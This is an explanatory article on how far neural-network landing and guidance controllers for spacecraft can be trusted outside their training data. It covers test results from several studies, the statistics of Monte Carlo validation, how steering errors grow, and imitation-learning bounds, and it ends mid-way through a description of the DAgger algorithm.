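# How far learned spacecraft and landing controllers can be trusted near the edge of their training, and how they are tested before use

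## What a learned landing controller is, and where its training ends

A learned landing controller is a small neural network that steers a spacecraft to a landing site. It computes an engine command from the craft's current position, velocity and mass, and repeats this every fraction of a second until touchdown. Similar networks can bring a craft to a docking port or steer it between planets. Engineers fit the steering rule to examples, or let a program find it by trial and error in a simulator, instead of writing it by hand. Either way, the training covers a limited range of situations, and a real descent can leave that range. Engineers therefore need to know how the network behaves near the edge of its training and past it before they let it control a real spacecraft.

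### From sensors to thrusters

Engineers usually split the steering of a spacecraft into navigation, guidance and control. Navigation uses sensor readings to estimate the craft's *state*, which for a lander means its position, velocity and mass, and often its orientation. Guidance chooses a path from that state to the target, and control fires the thrusters so that the craft follows the path. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Planetary Powered Descent and Landing* (Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro, 2018) describes how this worked on NASA's Mars Science Laboratory. At the start of powered descent, the last stretch on rocket engines, one program generated a trajectory in several phases and a second program tracked it with six feedback loops. The trajectory did not minimise fuel, and the guidance law could manage only small diversions.

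On most missions, people on the ground compute the spacecraft's path well before launch. Izzo, Blazquez and colleagues (2023), in *Optimality Principles in Spacecraft Neural Guidance and Control*, acknowledge that this approach has a long record of success but point out an inefficiency. When a spacecraft strays, a tracking controller steers it back to the planned path, even though the most efficient route to the target rarely goes that way. If it strays far enough, people on the ground have to compute a new path and send it up.

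The obvious remedy is to replan on board. In model predictive control, the computer solves an optimisation problem from the present state, carries out the first command of the solution, and then repeats the process. Izzo and colleagues attribute its slow adoption in space to weak on-board computers and to numerical solvers that engineers cannot fully rely on. Powered descent is one of the easier cases, because mathematicians have recast it as a convex problem, which solvers can solve within a guaranteed time. But Gaudet and colleagues note that this version treats the lander as a point mass, leaves out drag, and needs a separate controller to turn the desired thrust into engine commands.

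A guidance network replaces both the stored path and the solver. Papers from the European Space Agency (ESA) call it a guidance and control network, or G&CNET. *Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications* (Izzo, Meoni and colleagues, 2022) outlines a scheme in which the network receives the state from the navigation system and outputs commands for the actuators. These networks are tiny by current standards. Those trained in *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks* (Holt, Origer and Izzo, 2025) have three hidden layers of 32 neurons and about 2,500 parameters. A somewhat larger network, with 120 neurons in each of its three layers, ran 450 times a second on the processor of a small Parrot drone, and ESA's OPS-SAT satellite carries a similar chip.

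Learned controllers are attractive because they run fast on modest hardware and give a fresh command from whatever state the craft is in. But a plain feed-forward network returns a command for any numeric input, without flagging inputs that make no sense, whereas a solver that cannot find an answer usually reports that it failed.

### Where the examples come from

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system using the least time, fuel or energy. Once the task and the quantity to minimize are fixed, the current state *x* is enough, outside some special cases, to determine the best command, *u\*(x)*. This result from optimal control makes guidance networks possible. Nobody can write a formula for *u\*(x)* for a realistic lander, but a solver can compute it along one trajectory at a time, and a network can then interpolate between the trajectories.

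Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo (2016), in *Real-time optimal control via Deep Neural Networks*, did this for several landers. The simplest moves in two dimensions above the Moon and should land using the least propellant. Its engine can point freely and produces up to 44,000 newtons of thrust. The method uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, which pairs each state variable with a variable called a costate. Roughly, a costate measures how much a small change in its state variable would change the amount of propellant still to be burned. The costates follow their own differential equations and determine the command at every instant. Thrust points opposite to the velocity costates, and the throttle is fully open or fully shut depending on the sign of an expression called the switching function.

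The principle does not give the costates' initial values. A shooting method guesses them, integrates the equations forward, measures the lander's final error, and corrects the guess until the lander arrives at rest on the target. The method converges only if the first guess is close. Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo therefore solved an easier problem with a smooth throttle first and changed it step by step into the fuel-optimal problem. They then moved the starting state in small random steps, using each solution as the guess for the next. This produced 135,000 optimal trajectories for each lander. They took 100 points from each trajectory, giving 13.5 million pairs of state and command per lander.

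In later ESA work, Holt and colleagues generate training examples with far less computation. They solve a single trajectory, perturb the costates at its end, and generate the other trajectories backwards from there, which yields hundreds of thousands of optimal examples in seconds. But these examples form a bundle around one nominal flight. The designer has to choose how wide to make that bundle, so Holt and colleagues mix several bundles of different widths.

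Behavioural cloning trains the network on such pairs, adjusting it until its commands match those of the solver, the "expert" it copies. Reinforcement learning starts without any recorded trajectories. The network flies a simulated craft from random starting states, with random noise added to its commands. A reward function scores each flight, for instance on propellant use and the final errors in position and velocity, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the commands that scored well more likely. Gaudet and colleagues drew their starting states from the whole deployment ellipse, the area over which powered descent might begin. This kind of training also includes the states that the network's own bad flights led to, so the training region is probably wider than a cloned network's and certainly harder to describe.

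### Why a close copy can still crash

Write the simulator as a rule for how the state changes under a command *u*: *dx/dt = f(x, u)*. Here *f* contains gravity, the engine and the loss of mass. Put the network *N* in charge of the command and the rule becomes

*dx/dt = f(x, N(x))*

In the closed loop, the network's command *N(x)* depends on the state *x*, and the next state depends on the command. An expert flight uses the expert's command *u\*(x)* instead, and the imitation error is the difference between the two commands at the same state. Cloning measures that error at states on the expert's trajectories. In the closed loop, the network's own commands determine which states it reaches, so a small early error changes the later states it must respond to. Such errors can build up over a flight or die away.

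Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo used the average imitation error to rank networks against one another, not to measure how well they landed. To test landing, they integrated the closed-loop equation, which simulates the flight with the network in control. They counted a run of the simple lander as a success if it came within 10 metres of the target position and 0.7 metres per second of the target velocity.

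A simple calculation with their lander shows how much the two measures can differ. If we ignore the propellant burned while braking, a 10,000-kilogram craft falling straight down at 53 metres per second must open the throttle at a height of 500 metres to stop exactly at the ground. If the network opens it one second late and gets everything else right, the lander hits the ground at about 22 metres per second. The average error hardly changes, because the throttle command was wrong for only one second in a flight of perhaps forty. In *Pretrained Approximators for Low-Thrust Trajectory Cost and Reachability*, Zhang, Acciarini and colleagues (2026) give a related warning that, for networks that predict fuel use, a low average test error can hide large errors in the regions that matter.

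### Training, operating and reliable regions

For the same lander, every training trajectory began between 500 and 2,000 metres up and within 200 metres to either side of the target. The initial vertical velocity was between 30 metres per second downwards and 10 upwards, the initial horizontal speed was at most 10 metres per second, and the initial mass was between 8,000 and 12,000 kilograms. The *training region* consists of these starting states and all the states that the optimal trajectories pass through on the way down.

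The
 states on the training trajectories cover only a small part of those ranges. With this engine and lunar gravity, a fuel-optimal descent passes 100 metres at roughly 20 to 30 metres per second, in the middle of its final burn. A lander hovering at 100 metres is in no danger, and its height, speed and mass each fall within the values seen in training, but no training trajectory passes through that state. Checking each variable against its minimum and maximum would not reveal this.

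The mission determines the *operating region*, which is the set of all states the craft may actually be in. In an invented example, powered descent may begin at any height from 400 to 2,300 metres, with a downward speed of up to 35 metres per second and a craft mass between 8,500 and 11,500 kilograms. The possible masses all fall within the training range, but the possible heights and speeds extend beyond theirs.

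The *reliable region* is the set of states from which someone has shown that the controller meets its requirement, and it means little without the evidence for it. Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo simulated 1,000 landings of the fuel-optimal version from starts within the training ranges, and all succeeded. That is good evidence for those starts, that tolerance and that simulator, assuming perfect navigation. At 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. Random starts also rarely fall in the corners of the ranges, where a heavy lander starts low and fast. An engineer wants the operating region to lie wholly inside the reliable region. The training region is only a rough guide to the reliable region, which may be larger or smaller.

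### Four ways of leaving the training region

The most obvious way for a controller to end up outside its training is to start from a state the training didn't cover. On a typical Mars landing, as Gaudet and colleagues explain, the radar altimeters can't take readings until the heat shield drops away, and by then the craft may be anywhere in an area several kilometres across, with about a minute left to land. The designers have to guess that spread in advance when they choose the training ranges.

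A craft that starts well inside the training region can still drift out of it gradually, as the network's small errors push it sideways into states for which there were no examples. Izzo and colleagues attribute much of this drift in earlier cloning work to sparse training sets, which could make the closed loop unstable. One known remedy, DAgger, flies the network, collects the states it reaches, has the solver compute the right commands for them, and trains the network again. This works, but it needs many more solver runs, which are already the computationally demanding part of cloning.

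A wrong state estimate is harder to detect from on board. The network receives the navigation system's estimate, *x̂*, rather than the true state, *x*, so the loop is *dx/dt = f(x, N(x̂))*. The input can look ordinary even when the craft is not where the estimate puts it. Holt and colleagues simulated a landing on the comet 67P/Churyumov–Gerasimenko with estimate errors of up to 5 metres and 0.1 metres per second in each direction. These errors are modest for a craft that starts almost 9 kilometres from the comet's centre at about 1.5 metres per second, but they still carried the cloned network's flights well outside the bundle of training trajectories.

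The real dynamics can also differ from the simulator's. Propellant sloshes, thrusters misfire, and the gravity of an asteroid is uncertain until a craft has spent time near it. The command can then be wrong even in a state that the training covered thoroughly, because the network learned commands that were right for a different *f*. The lander that must brake at 500 metres is an example. If its engine delivers 10 per cent less thrust than the simulated one, a network that copies the expert perfectly will open the throttle on time, but the lander will still hit the ground at about 21 metres per second. Feedback cannot correct this, because the throttle is already fully open. Real drones have had milder versions of this problem. In flights that Izzo and colleagues review, turning forces missing from the model made the aircraft dive and overshoot its target, and flights improved once the network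 received the difference between predicted and measured forces as an extra input.

Holt and colleagues report results for starting errors, estimate errors and thrust errors separately, with 200 simulated flights for each. This helps show which disturbance a network cannot handle, but a real descent involves all three at once.

### What it means to be still in control

Few designers expect a network to stay in control until the craft has landed or docked. Origer, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks*, think it unlikely that one network would fly an entire mission. In their interplanetary example, the craft flies on low thrust for about 4.6 years, until it is within 924,000 kilometres of the target planet. A different scheme would probably take over there and remove the remaining errors with a couple of strong engine burns. They trained the network to go all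 the way to the planet but judged it only at this boundary.

Such a boundary is an *event manifold*, the surface in state space where a phase ends. The craft is under control if it reaches that surface within limits the next controller can handle. Any error at the end of one phase carries over into the starting state of the next, whose controller is reliable only within its own region.

Cloned landers especially need something else to take over once they reach the target. The fuel-optimal examples they learn from end there and use only full or zero throttle, so they include none of the steady thrust that hovering requires. When Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo kept the simple lander running after it reached the target, it oscillated above it.

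For a landing, the surface at which the controller is examined is usually a fixed height above the ground. *High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows* (2025) examines a network for landing on comet 67P at a height of 250 metres. Given a small spread of starting positions and masses, the craft reaches that height at less than 0.23 metres per second in 99.76 per cent of cases. Whether that is slow enough depends on what controls the craft for the last 250 metres.

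## Landing networks started outside their training region

The simplest way to test a network outside its training region is to start it there and count the successful landings. Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo did this in the last part of their landing study, which appeared in 2016 and, in its journal version, in 2018. The experiment is early but still useful, because they report the starting ranges in full and base each success rate on 1,000 simulated flights.

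### Four vehicles and their tolerances

All four vehicles in the study move in a vertical plane above a landing point. The quadcopter is a one-kilogram drone in Earth's gravity. The other three are spacecraft of 8 to 12 tonnes above the Moon. The simple spacecraft from the previous section can instantly point its engine in any direction. The reaction-wheel spacecraft must first turn its whole body with a spinning wheel, at no more than 4 degrees per second. The thrust-vectoring rocket steers by tilting its engine up to 10 degrees, so it also has to control how fast it rotates. The state has five variables for the quadcopter and the simple spacecraft, six for the reaction-wheel spacecraft and seven for the rocket.

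Two networks control each vehicle, one for thrust and one for steering. Each network has four hidden layers of 32 neurons and about 3,400 parameters. Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo found that depth mattered more than size. A network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons had about a quarter as many parameters as one with a single hidden layer of 512, but its imitation error was smaller on all four commands they compared.

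They trained every vehicle for two objectives. One penalises the square of the thrust and gives smoother commands. The other asks for the shortest time (for the quadcopter) or the least propellant (for the spacecraft), and its thrust commands jump between extremes. From starts inside the training ranges, the networks did well on both:

| Vehicle | Starting positions | Tolerance at the target | Success, smooth objective | Success, time or propellant |
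|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2.5–20 m up, within 5 m sideways | 0.1 m, 0.1 m/s, 1° | 100% | 100% |
| Simple spacecraft | 500–2,000 m up, within 200 m sideways | 10 m, 0.7 m/s | 100% | 100% |
| Reaction-wheel spacecraft | 500–2,000 m up, within 200 m sideways | 10 m, 0.7 m/s, 1° | 100% | 98.3% |
| Thrust-vectoring rocket | 500–2,000 m up, within 10 m sideways | 10 m, 0.7 m/s, 0.02°, 0.004°/s | 99.0% | 95.0% |

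The tolerances are roughly 0.5 to 1 per cent of the range that each variable covers in the training data, so they have little to do with what a landing leg can survive. The rocket hardly tilts in its training flights, so it must finish within 0.02 degrees of upright, while the reaction-wheel craft is allowed a full degree. This makes the rocket's 95 per cent a stricter result than it looks. The scoring is lenient in another respect, because it uses the moment when the vehicle comes closest to the target state and, as Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo describe it, a dip below ground level on the way does not end the flight.

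Even inside the training ranges, 17 of the reaction-wheel craft's 1,000 propellant-saving flights failed, as did 50 of the rocket's. The rocket's training data may partly explain its failures. The solver could not find optimal trajectories from arbitrary starts in the rocket's training ranges, so the search for examples always began at a perfectly vertical descent and moved outwards from there. As a result, the examples are concentrated around that descent and sparse near the limits of the ranges.

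### Success rates in the outer regions

For the outer tests, Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo changed only the starting position, keeping initial speeds, tilts and masses within the training ranges. They extended the quadcopter's starting area by 5 or 10 metres both sideways and in height. For the two spacecraft, they extended it by 100 metres sideways and 1,000 in height, or by 200 and 2,000. If all the added height is at the top, the spacecraft's highest starts were at 3,000 and 4,000 metres. Each outer region excludes the area inside it. They did not include the rocket in these tests, and they used the smooth objective for the quadcopter.

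| Vehicle | Starting region | Success | Mean miss | Mean speed error | Mean tilt error | Extra cost over the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Training ranges | 100% | 0.014 m | 0.027 m/s | 0.36° | 1.82% |
| | Up to 5 m beyond | 84.4% | 0.036 m | 0.077 m/s | 0.34° | 3.53% |
| | 5 to 10 m beyond | 75.0% | 0.29 m | 0.21 m/s | 1.63° | 5.59% |
| Simple spacecraft | Training ranges | 100% | 2.47 m | 0.12 m/s | – | 0.45% |
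| | First extension | 88.8% | 27.71 m | 0.29 m/s | – | 0.64% |
| | Second extension | 57.8% | 521.44 m | 1.741 m/s | – | 1.31% |
| Reaction-wheel spacecraft | Training ranges | 98.3% | 2.90 m | 0.073 m/s | 0.31° | 0.72% |
| | First extension | 57.9% | 9.34 m | 0.28 m/s | 0.35° | 1.13% |
| | Second extension | 34.9% | 9.48 m | 1.72 m/s | 0.58° | 0.86% |

One row needs a correction. Beside the outer results, the paper lists a mean miss of 0.40 metres for the simple spacecraft inside its training ranges, but its table of inner results gives that figure for the smooth objective and 2.47 metres for the propellant-saving one. This is probably a copying error, and the success rates are the same either way.

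With 1,000 flights per region, chance shifts a success rate by at most about 3 percentage points, so the drops in success are real. Physics doesn't explain them, since a higher start leaves more room to brake. But a higher start also means the spacecraft reaches lower altitudes at speeds it didn't encounter in training. Ignoring the propellant burned, a 10,000-kilogram lander that starts at 4,000 metres, falling at 30 metres per second, has to start braking at roughly 1,580 metres, when it is falling at about 94 metres per second. A training flight that fell straight down could pass that height at no more than about 48 metres per second.

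The last column of the table covers successful flights only. For the reaction-wheel craft, the extra cost drops from 1.13 to 0.86 per cent between the two extensions, while the success rate drops from 57.9 to 34.9 per cent. The extra cost fell because more flights failed and were left out of the figure, not because the network became more efficient further out.

### Near misses and wild ones

In the second extension, the simple spacecraft succeeds far more often than the reaction-wheel craft, yet its average miss is 521 metres, compared with 9.5 metres. The simple spacecraft's successful flights all end within 10 metres of the target, so the 42 per cent of flights that failed must account for nearly the whole average, with a mean miss of about 1.2 kilometres. The reaction-wheel craft's average miss is within the 10-metre tolerance, but its mean speed error is two and a half times the limit,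 so its failed flights averaged a speed error of roughly 2.3 to 2.6 metres per second.

Which network is better depends on whether another controller can take over near the ground and remove the last few metres per second. If one can, the reaction-wheel network is better despite its lower success rate, because it delivers the craft to a useful place almost every time. That controller could not rescue a lander that is a kilometre from the site with little propellant left.

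Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo conclude that control by the networks is "safe in terms of avoiding catastrophic failures for conditions that are far from nominal". This is wrong for the simple spacecraft, since they also report that some of its flights from the outer regions became "catastrophic trajectories" that ended far from the target. The conclusion is fair for the reaction-wheel craft, which always passed close to the target, and roughly fair for the quadcopter.

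An earlier conference paper, *Optimal Real-Time Landing Using Deep Networks* (Sánchez-Sánchez, Izzo and Hennes, 2016), ended with the same claim, but without the words about conditions far from nominal. One of its craft, steered by a main engine and two side thrusters, succeeded in 70 per cent of flights that started inside its training ranges, 54 per cent of those that started up to a kilometre higher, and 25 per cent of those that started up to two kilometres higher. Some of the failed flights moved up and down above the target without reaching it. The rest, which presumably crashed, made up 5, 22 and 74 per cent of the flights, respectively.

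Their other craft, which turned with a spinning wheel, landed every time from up to a kilometre above its training ranges. The later study's craft succeeded 57.9 per cent of the time, but its task was harder. It had to reach a particular point and arrive upright, while the earlier craft only had to slow to within 1 metre per second of its target velocity at a height of 10 metres, wherever it was horizontally. The training data and the networks also differed, so the requirement may not explain the whole gap. Still, the region where a network is reliable depends on the landing requirement as well as the network, and it can shrink considerably when the craft must also reach a particular site.

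From the successes outside the training region, both papers suggest that the networks have learned the solution to the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which gives the best command in every state, including those no training flight passed through. The best evidence is that quadcopters started below the landing point climbed to it, which no training flight had required. Several vehicles also hovered near the target after arriving. But a network that had learned the solution should not fail on 65 per cent of starts from higher up. It seems more likely that the fitted function keeps giving sensible commands for some distance beyond its examples, and that this distance varies between vehicles.

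### Where the failures lie

A success rate of 88.8 per cent could mean scattered failures throughout a region or certain failure in one part of it, and an engineer would treat these very differently. *Reinforcement Learning Guidance for Pinpoint Landing on Mars* (Solari, 2017), a master's thesis at Delft, includes maps that distinguish the two cases. Solari trained a network by reinforcement learning, then tested it from a grid of starting positions and velocities twice as wide as the training grid. For comparison, he tested the guidance formula from the Apollo Moon landings from the same starts. A flight failed if it missed the target position by more than 2 metres or the target velocity by more than 0.5 metres per second.

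The starting position made little difference. Both controllers failed on roughly 25 to 35 per cent of flights from any given position. The starting velocity mattered much more. Near the planned vertical and downrange velocities neither controller failed at all, and at the fastest descent on the grid both always did. In between, the network's failures were patchy. With a descent speed of 102 metres per second and a sideways speed of 30, it failed from every position; with a sideways speed of 6 in the same direction, it failed from none. (Solari calls this a change of "only a few meters per second", which undersells the 24 in his example.)

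The Apollo formula fails in a regular pattern because it commands more thrust than the engine can produce, and an engineer can calculate in advance where that will happen. Engineers had no similar way to predict where the network would fail. At slow descents, where the Apollo formula never failed, the network failed on between none and half of the flights, depending on the downrange speed. Solari expects another network trained in the same way to fail under different conditions, so each network needs its own tests.

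He also found failures inside the training bounds. When he trained networks to divert to a new landing site in mid-descent, one failed for some of the sites that training had targeted. Each round of training used only 33 trajectories, with two values for each state variable, and he attributes the failures to combinations between those values that training had not covered. The same network could also reach a much larger area than he had trained it for. Its reliable region extended beyond the training region on some sides and had holes in it.

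### New starts from the old ranges

Testing a controller inside its training ranges is therefore worthwhile, but it shows less than some papers claim. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Optimal Control for Irregular Asteroid Landings Using Deep Neural Networks*, trained a controller to land on the asteroid Eros. They computed 10,000 optimal trajectories from random positions in a cube 10 kilometres on a side, then tested the networks from 300 new random starts in the same cube. Position errors stayed within 10 metres along each axis and velocity errors within 4 centimetres per second. They argue that because the state changes continuously during a flight, the networks must have met states outside the training set, and that landing anyway shows "excellent generalization ability".

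The first half of the argument is true of almost any test, because two random starts practically never coincide, but it does not show that the new starts were far from the old ones. With 10,000 training starts in that cube, a new start is on average about 260 metres from the nearest one. The networks had to interpolate, filling in the gaps between examples. Extrapolation means giving good commands beyond the outermost examples, and none of the 300 flights began there. The starting velocities were even more confined, to 1 centimetre per second in each direction, so the test does not show how the networks would handle a lander that arrives with ten times that velocity.

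In another test, Cheng and colleagues did leave the training conditions by changing the asteroid's gravity. With gravity at half its expected strength, the mean position error grew from about 3 metres to about 77 metres. This was much less accurate than the 300 flights, but still much better than a precomputed plan flown without corrections, which missed by more than a kilometre.

The same argument is still in use. *Optimality-Informed Neural Networks for Lunar Landing Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes 80 random starts as "genuinely out-of-sample" because they come from a different random-number seed than the training starts, but the new seed only gives new points within the same operating envelope. In *Fuel-optimal powered descent guidance for lunar pinpoint landing using neural networks* (2024), few landings succeeded from random starts in a defined range, so the test used 100 starts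 from the dataset and counted a landing as successful if its speed error was below 5 metres per second. That limit is seven times looser than the one Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo set for their spacecraft, and starts taken from the dataset do not even test interpolation properly.

Tests of true extrapolation tend to be small. *Real-time optimal control for attitude-constrained solar sailcrafts via neural networks* (2023) reports 30 transfers to the orbit of Mars from starting states outside the training set, and 20 succeeded. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 47 to 83 per cent. The paper's claim of accuracy is based on the average error of the 20 successful transfers.

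### What a thousand landings can show

These tests are all Monte Carlo tests, in which random starts stand in for every start that might occur. Suppose that a network fails on a fraction *p* of the starts that the test could draw. The chance that *n* independent flights all succeed is then

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If the true failure rate *p* were 0.3 per cent or higher, the chance of *n* = 1,000 flights without a failure would be at most about 5 per cent. That is the basis of the 95 per cent bound already given for the simple spacecraft. For any large number of flights without a failure, the bound is close to 3 divided by *n*, which gives 1 per cent for 300 flights and 3 per cent for 100. *Real-Time Optimal Guidance and Control for Interplanetary Transfers Using Deep Networks* (2020) used 100 flights from each of four regions of increasing size around the planned start. That is a good way to find roughly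 where the success rate drops, but even with a perfect score in one region, the bound on the failure rate there is still about 3 per cent.

A mission may need a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 29,956 flights without a failure, the solution to *(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05*. If one flight fails, the total needed rises to about 47,400. The network has to be much better than the requirement to have a fair chance of passing. A network with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would complete 29,956 flights without a failure only 5 per cent of the time, while one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would do so about 74 per cent of the time.

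Running that many flights is practical in a simple simulator. Solari simulated 33 Mars landings in about 15 seconds on a laptop processor, and at that speed 30,000 would take less than four hours.

Choosing the right starts is harder. The bound holds only for starts drawn the same way as those in the test. If a network always fails in a slice holding 0.1 per cent of its starting region, a uniform sample of 1,000 starts has a 37 per cent chance of missing that slice. If the earlier phases of flight put the real spacecraft there 5 per cent of the time, the mission would fail that often despite a perfect test result.

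Extra state variables make this worse. The thrust-vectoring rocket has seven, and a start is near a corner if every variable lies in the top or bottom tenth of its range. Only about one uniform random start in 78,000 qualifies, so 1,000 flights have little more than a 1 per cent chance of including any. Yet about four starts in five have at least one variable in an outer tenth, so the sample appears to cover the edges well even though it almost certainly includes no start with all seven variables near their limits.

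Some of those combinations are the most dangerous starts in the region. A 12,000-kilogram rocket at 500 metres, falling at 40 metres per second, has the worst mass, height and speed in its ranges. If its engine matches the simple spacecraft's, it must reach full thrust within about a second and a half, compared with about 20 seconds for a rocket in the middle of all three ranges. Even ignoring the other variables, a test of 1,000 flights with starts drawn uniformly from the region would include, on average, only one with all three of these variables in the worst tenth of their ranges, and more than a third of such tests would include none.

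Testers can fix this by deliberately starting some test flights in the corners. Before its random test, the 2026 lunar study checked the centre, every corner and one interior point of its envelope. That took six cases, so the envelope must have had four corners. A box in seven variables has 128 corners. Flying the rocket from each of them would take about an eighth of the flights that Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo used per region, but it would not find gaps in the interior like those in Solari's training.

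## How small steering errors grow into a missed target

A lunar lander can easily pick up an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared. At full thrust and a mass of 10,000 kilograms, the simple spacecraft from the earlier tests accelerates at 4.4 metres per second squared, so pointing its engine 0.13 degrees off produces an error that large. If nothing corrects a constant acceleration error *a*, then after *t* seconds the velocity is off by *at* and the position by *½at²*. After 100 seconds, the errors are 1 metre per second and 50 metres, which exceed the craft's tolerances of 0.7 metres per second and 10 metres. After a 40-second descent, they are 0.4 metres per second and 8 metres, just within the tolerances, so the landing counts as a success.

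The timing of the errors matters too. If the same error pushes the craft to the right for 25 seconds, to the left for 50 and to the right again for 25, the craft strays by up to 6.25 metres on the way but arrives exactly on target with no velocity error, even though the average size of the error is the same as in the flight that missed by 50 metres.

Both calculations use errors that follow a fixed schedule, but in the closed loop the errors depend on how far the craft has already drifted. This dependence can shrink or enlarge the drift.

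### How fast the gap can grow

Suppose that the network and the expert each fly the craft from the same starting state. Call the state on the network's flight *x* and the state on the expert's flight *y*. The difference between them changes at the rate

*f(x, N(x)) − f(y, u\*(y))*

Adding and subtracting *f(x, u\*(x))* splits this into two parts:

*[f(x, N(x)) − f(x, u\*(x))] + [f(x, u\*(x)) − f(y, u\*(y))]*

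The left bracket is the effect of the network's imitation error at *x*. Assume that it never exceeds some number *ε*. The right bracket compares how the craft would move under the expert's control from two different states. Assume that this is at most *L* times the distance between them. The size of the gap, *e*, then satisfies *de/dt ≤ Le + ε*. If the gap starts at zero, it follows that

*e(t) ≤ (ε/L)(exp(Lt) − 1)*

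If *ε* is 0.05 metres per second and *L* is 0.1 per second, the limit is 0.86 metres after 10 seconds, about 200 metres after 60 seconds and 11 kilometres after 100 seconds.

This is an upper limit, and real errors often grow more slowly. The uncorrected position error above grew only with the square of time. An error grows exponentially only if it causes further error. Gravity has this effect weakly, because a craft that is slightly too high is pulled down less and, at the same thrust, rises further above its planned path. Near the Moon's surface, a height error takes about 12 minutes to grow 2.7 times larger this way, so the effect hardly matters in a forty-second landing. A network can make errors grow much faster if its commands push the craft away from its planned path, and push harder the further off it is.

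Corrective steering changes the sign. If the expert's control shrinks the gap at a rate *k*, then *de/dt ≤ −ke + ε* and

*e(t) ≤ e(0)exp(−kt) + (ε/k)(1 − exp(−kt))*

Any starting error fades, and the remaining error settles at no more than *ε/k*. With the same *ε* and a *k* of 0.1 per second, this limit is 0.5 metres, however long the flight lasts.

Both bounds need the imitation error at *x*, on the network's flight, but cloning measures it at *y*, on the expert's. Adding and subtracting *f(y, N(y))* instead gives a bound that uses the error on the expert's flights. However, *L* or *k* must then describe the craft under the network's control, and the training error gives no information about that. In fuel-optimal landers, the ideal throttle jumps from zero to full, so two almost identical states on either side of the jump get very different commands, and no finite *L* covers them.

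### Past the edge of the training data

An invented example shows what happens when the imitation error rises outside the training region. A craft follows a planned path, and *e* is its sideways offset in metres. Correct steering shrinks the offset at 0.1*e* metres per second. The training data cover offsets up to 1 metre, and within that range the network's errors push the craft outwards at 0.05 metres per second. Beyond 1 metre, they push it outwards by a further 0.3(*e* − 1) metres per second. So

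*de/dt = −0.1e + 0.05* up to 1 metre, and

*de/dt = −0.1e + 0.05 + 0.3(e − 1) = 0.2e − 0.25* beyond it.

Inside the training region, the correction and the error balance at an offset of 0.5 metres, and every craft that starts in that region drifts towards that offset. They balance again at 1.25 metres, but a craft slightly inside that point moves back towards 0.5 metres, while one slightly outside it moves away faster and faster.

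| Starting offset | After 10 s | After 20 s | After 40 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.32 m | 0.43 m | 0.49 m |
| 1.00 m | 0.68 m | 0.57 m | 0.51 m |
| 1.24 m | 1.18 m | 0.84 m | 0.55 m |
| 1.26 m | 1.32 m | 1.80 m | 31 m |
| 1.50 m | 3.10 m | 14.9 m | 746 m |

The reliable region extends 25 centimetres past the training region and then ends abruptly. Two craft that start 2 centimetres apart, on either side of its edge at 1.25 metres, are about 30 metres apart after 40 seconds. The failing craft's offset grows by only 6 centimetres in the first 10 seconds, so a short test would probably miss the failure.

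In Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo's tests, the success rate fell gradually with distance from the training ranges. A sharp boundary between success and failure can also produce this pattern. A lander's state has at least five variables, and the boundary can lie at a different distance in each direction, so a random sample of starting states can include some on both sides. The simple spacecraft's failed flights missed by about 1.2 kilometres on average, which looks more like runaway error growth than small errors adding up.

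Where the edge lies depends on four numbers. If steering corrects at a rate *k*, the network's error inside the training region is *b*, the training data extend to *R*, and the error beyond *R* rises by *s* for every extra metre, the tipping point is at

*e = (sR − b)/(s − k)*

If *s* is smaller than *k*, and the craft can settle inside the training region, there is no tipping point, so the craft comes back from anywhere. A network can therefore be reliable far outside its training region if its errors grow slowly enough there.

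A steady disturbance, such as a thruster that pushes slightly to one side, adds to *b*. An extra 0.04 metres per second moves the resting offset out to 0.9 metres and the tipping point in to 1.05 metres. A craft that starts 1.2 metres off course then drifts further and further away, although it would have recovered from either the bad start or the disturbance alone. Holt and colleagues tested starting errors and thrust errors separately, which can miss this kind of failure. With an extra 0.06 metres per second, no offset is safe, and even a craft that starts exactly on its path leaves the training region after about 24 seconds and never returns.

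### Why mistakes can cost the square of the flight time

Computer scientists found the same problem in imitation learning, the study of copying an expert's behaviour. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on how much worse the copy can do than the expert. The task has *T* steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. If the copy departs from the expert's action with probability *ε* in the states that the expert visits, its total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most *T²ε*, a bound that grows with the square of the task's length.

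If the copy has probability *ε* of making a mistake at each step, the chance of a mistake somewhere in *T* steps is at most *Tε*. After a mistake, the copy may be in states unlike any in its training, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step, up to *T* steps in all. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most *T*²*ε*, which is 10 for 100 steps and a mistake probability of 0.001. If each mistake affected only one step, the expected number would be 0.1.

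Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some tasks do get this bad, so a better bound needs further assumptions. They prove a bound of *uTε*, where *ε* is the mistake rate in the states that the copy itself visits, and *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* stays small and the cost grows only in proportion to *T*.

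Whether a lander meets that condition depends on how much thrust it has to spare. During a coast, a second of wrong thrust may waste only a little propellant. But if the final burn starts a second late, as in the earlier braking example, even the expert can't save the lander, and *u* is the cost of losing it. A descent plan that keeps some thrust in reserve makes *u* smaller but uses more propellant.

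### Training on the network's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' bound requires a low mistake rate in the states that the copy reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects training data in those states:

1. Record some of the expert's runs and train a first controller on them.
2. Let the controller run, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the correct action for each of those states.
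4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new controller on the whole set.
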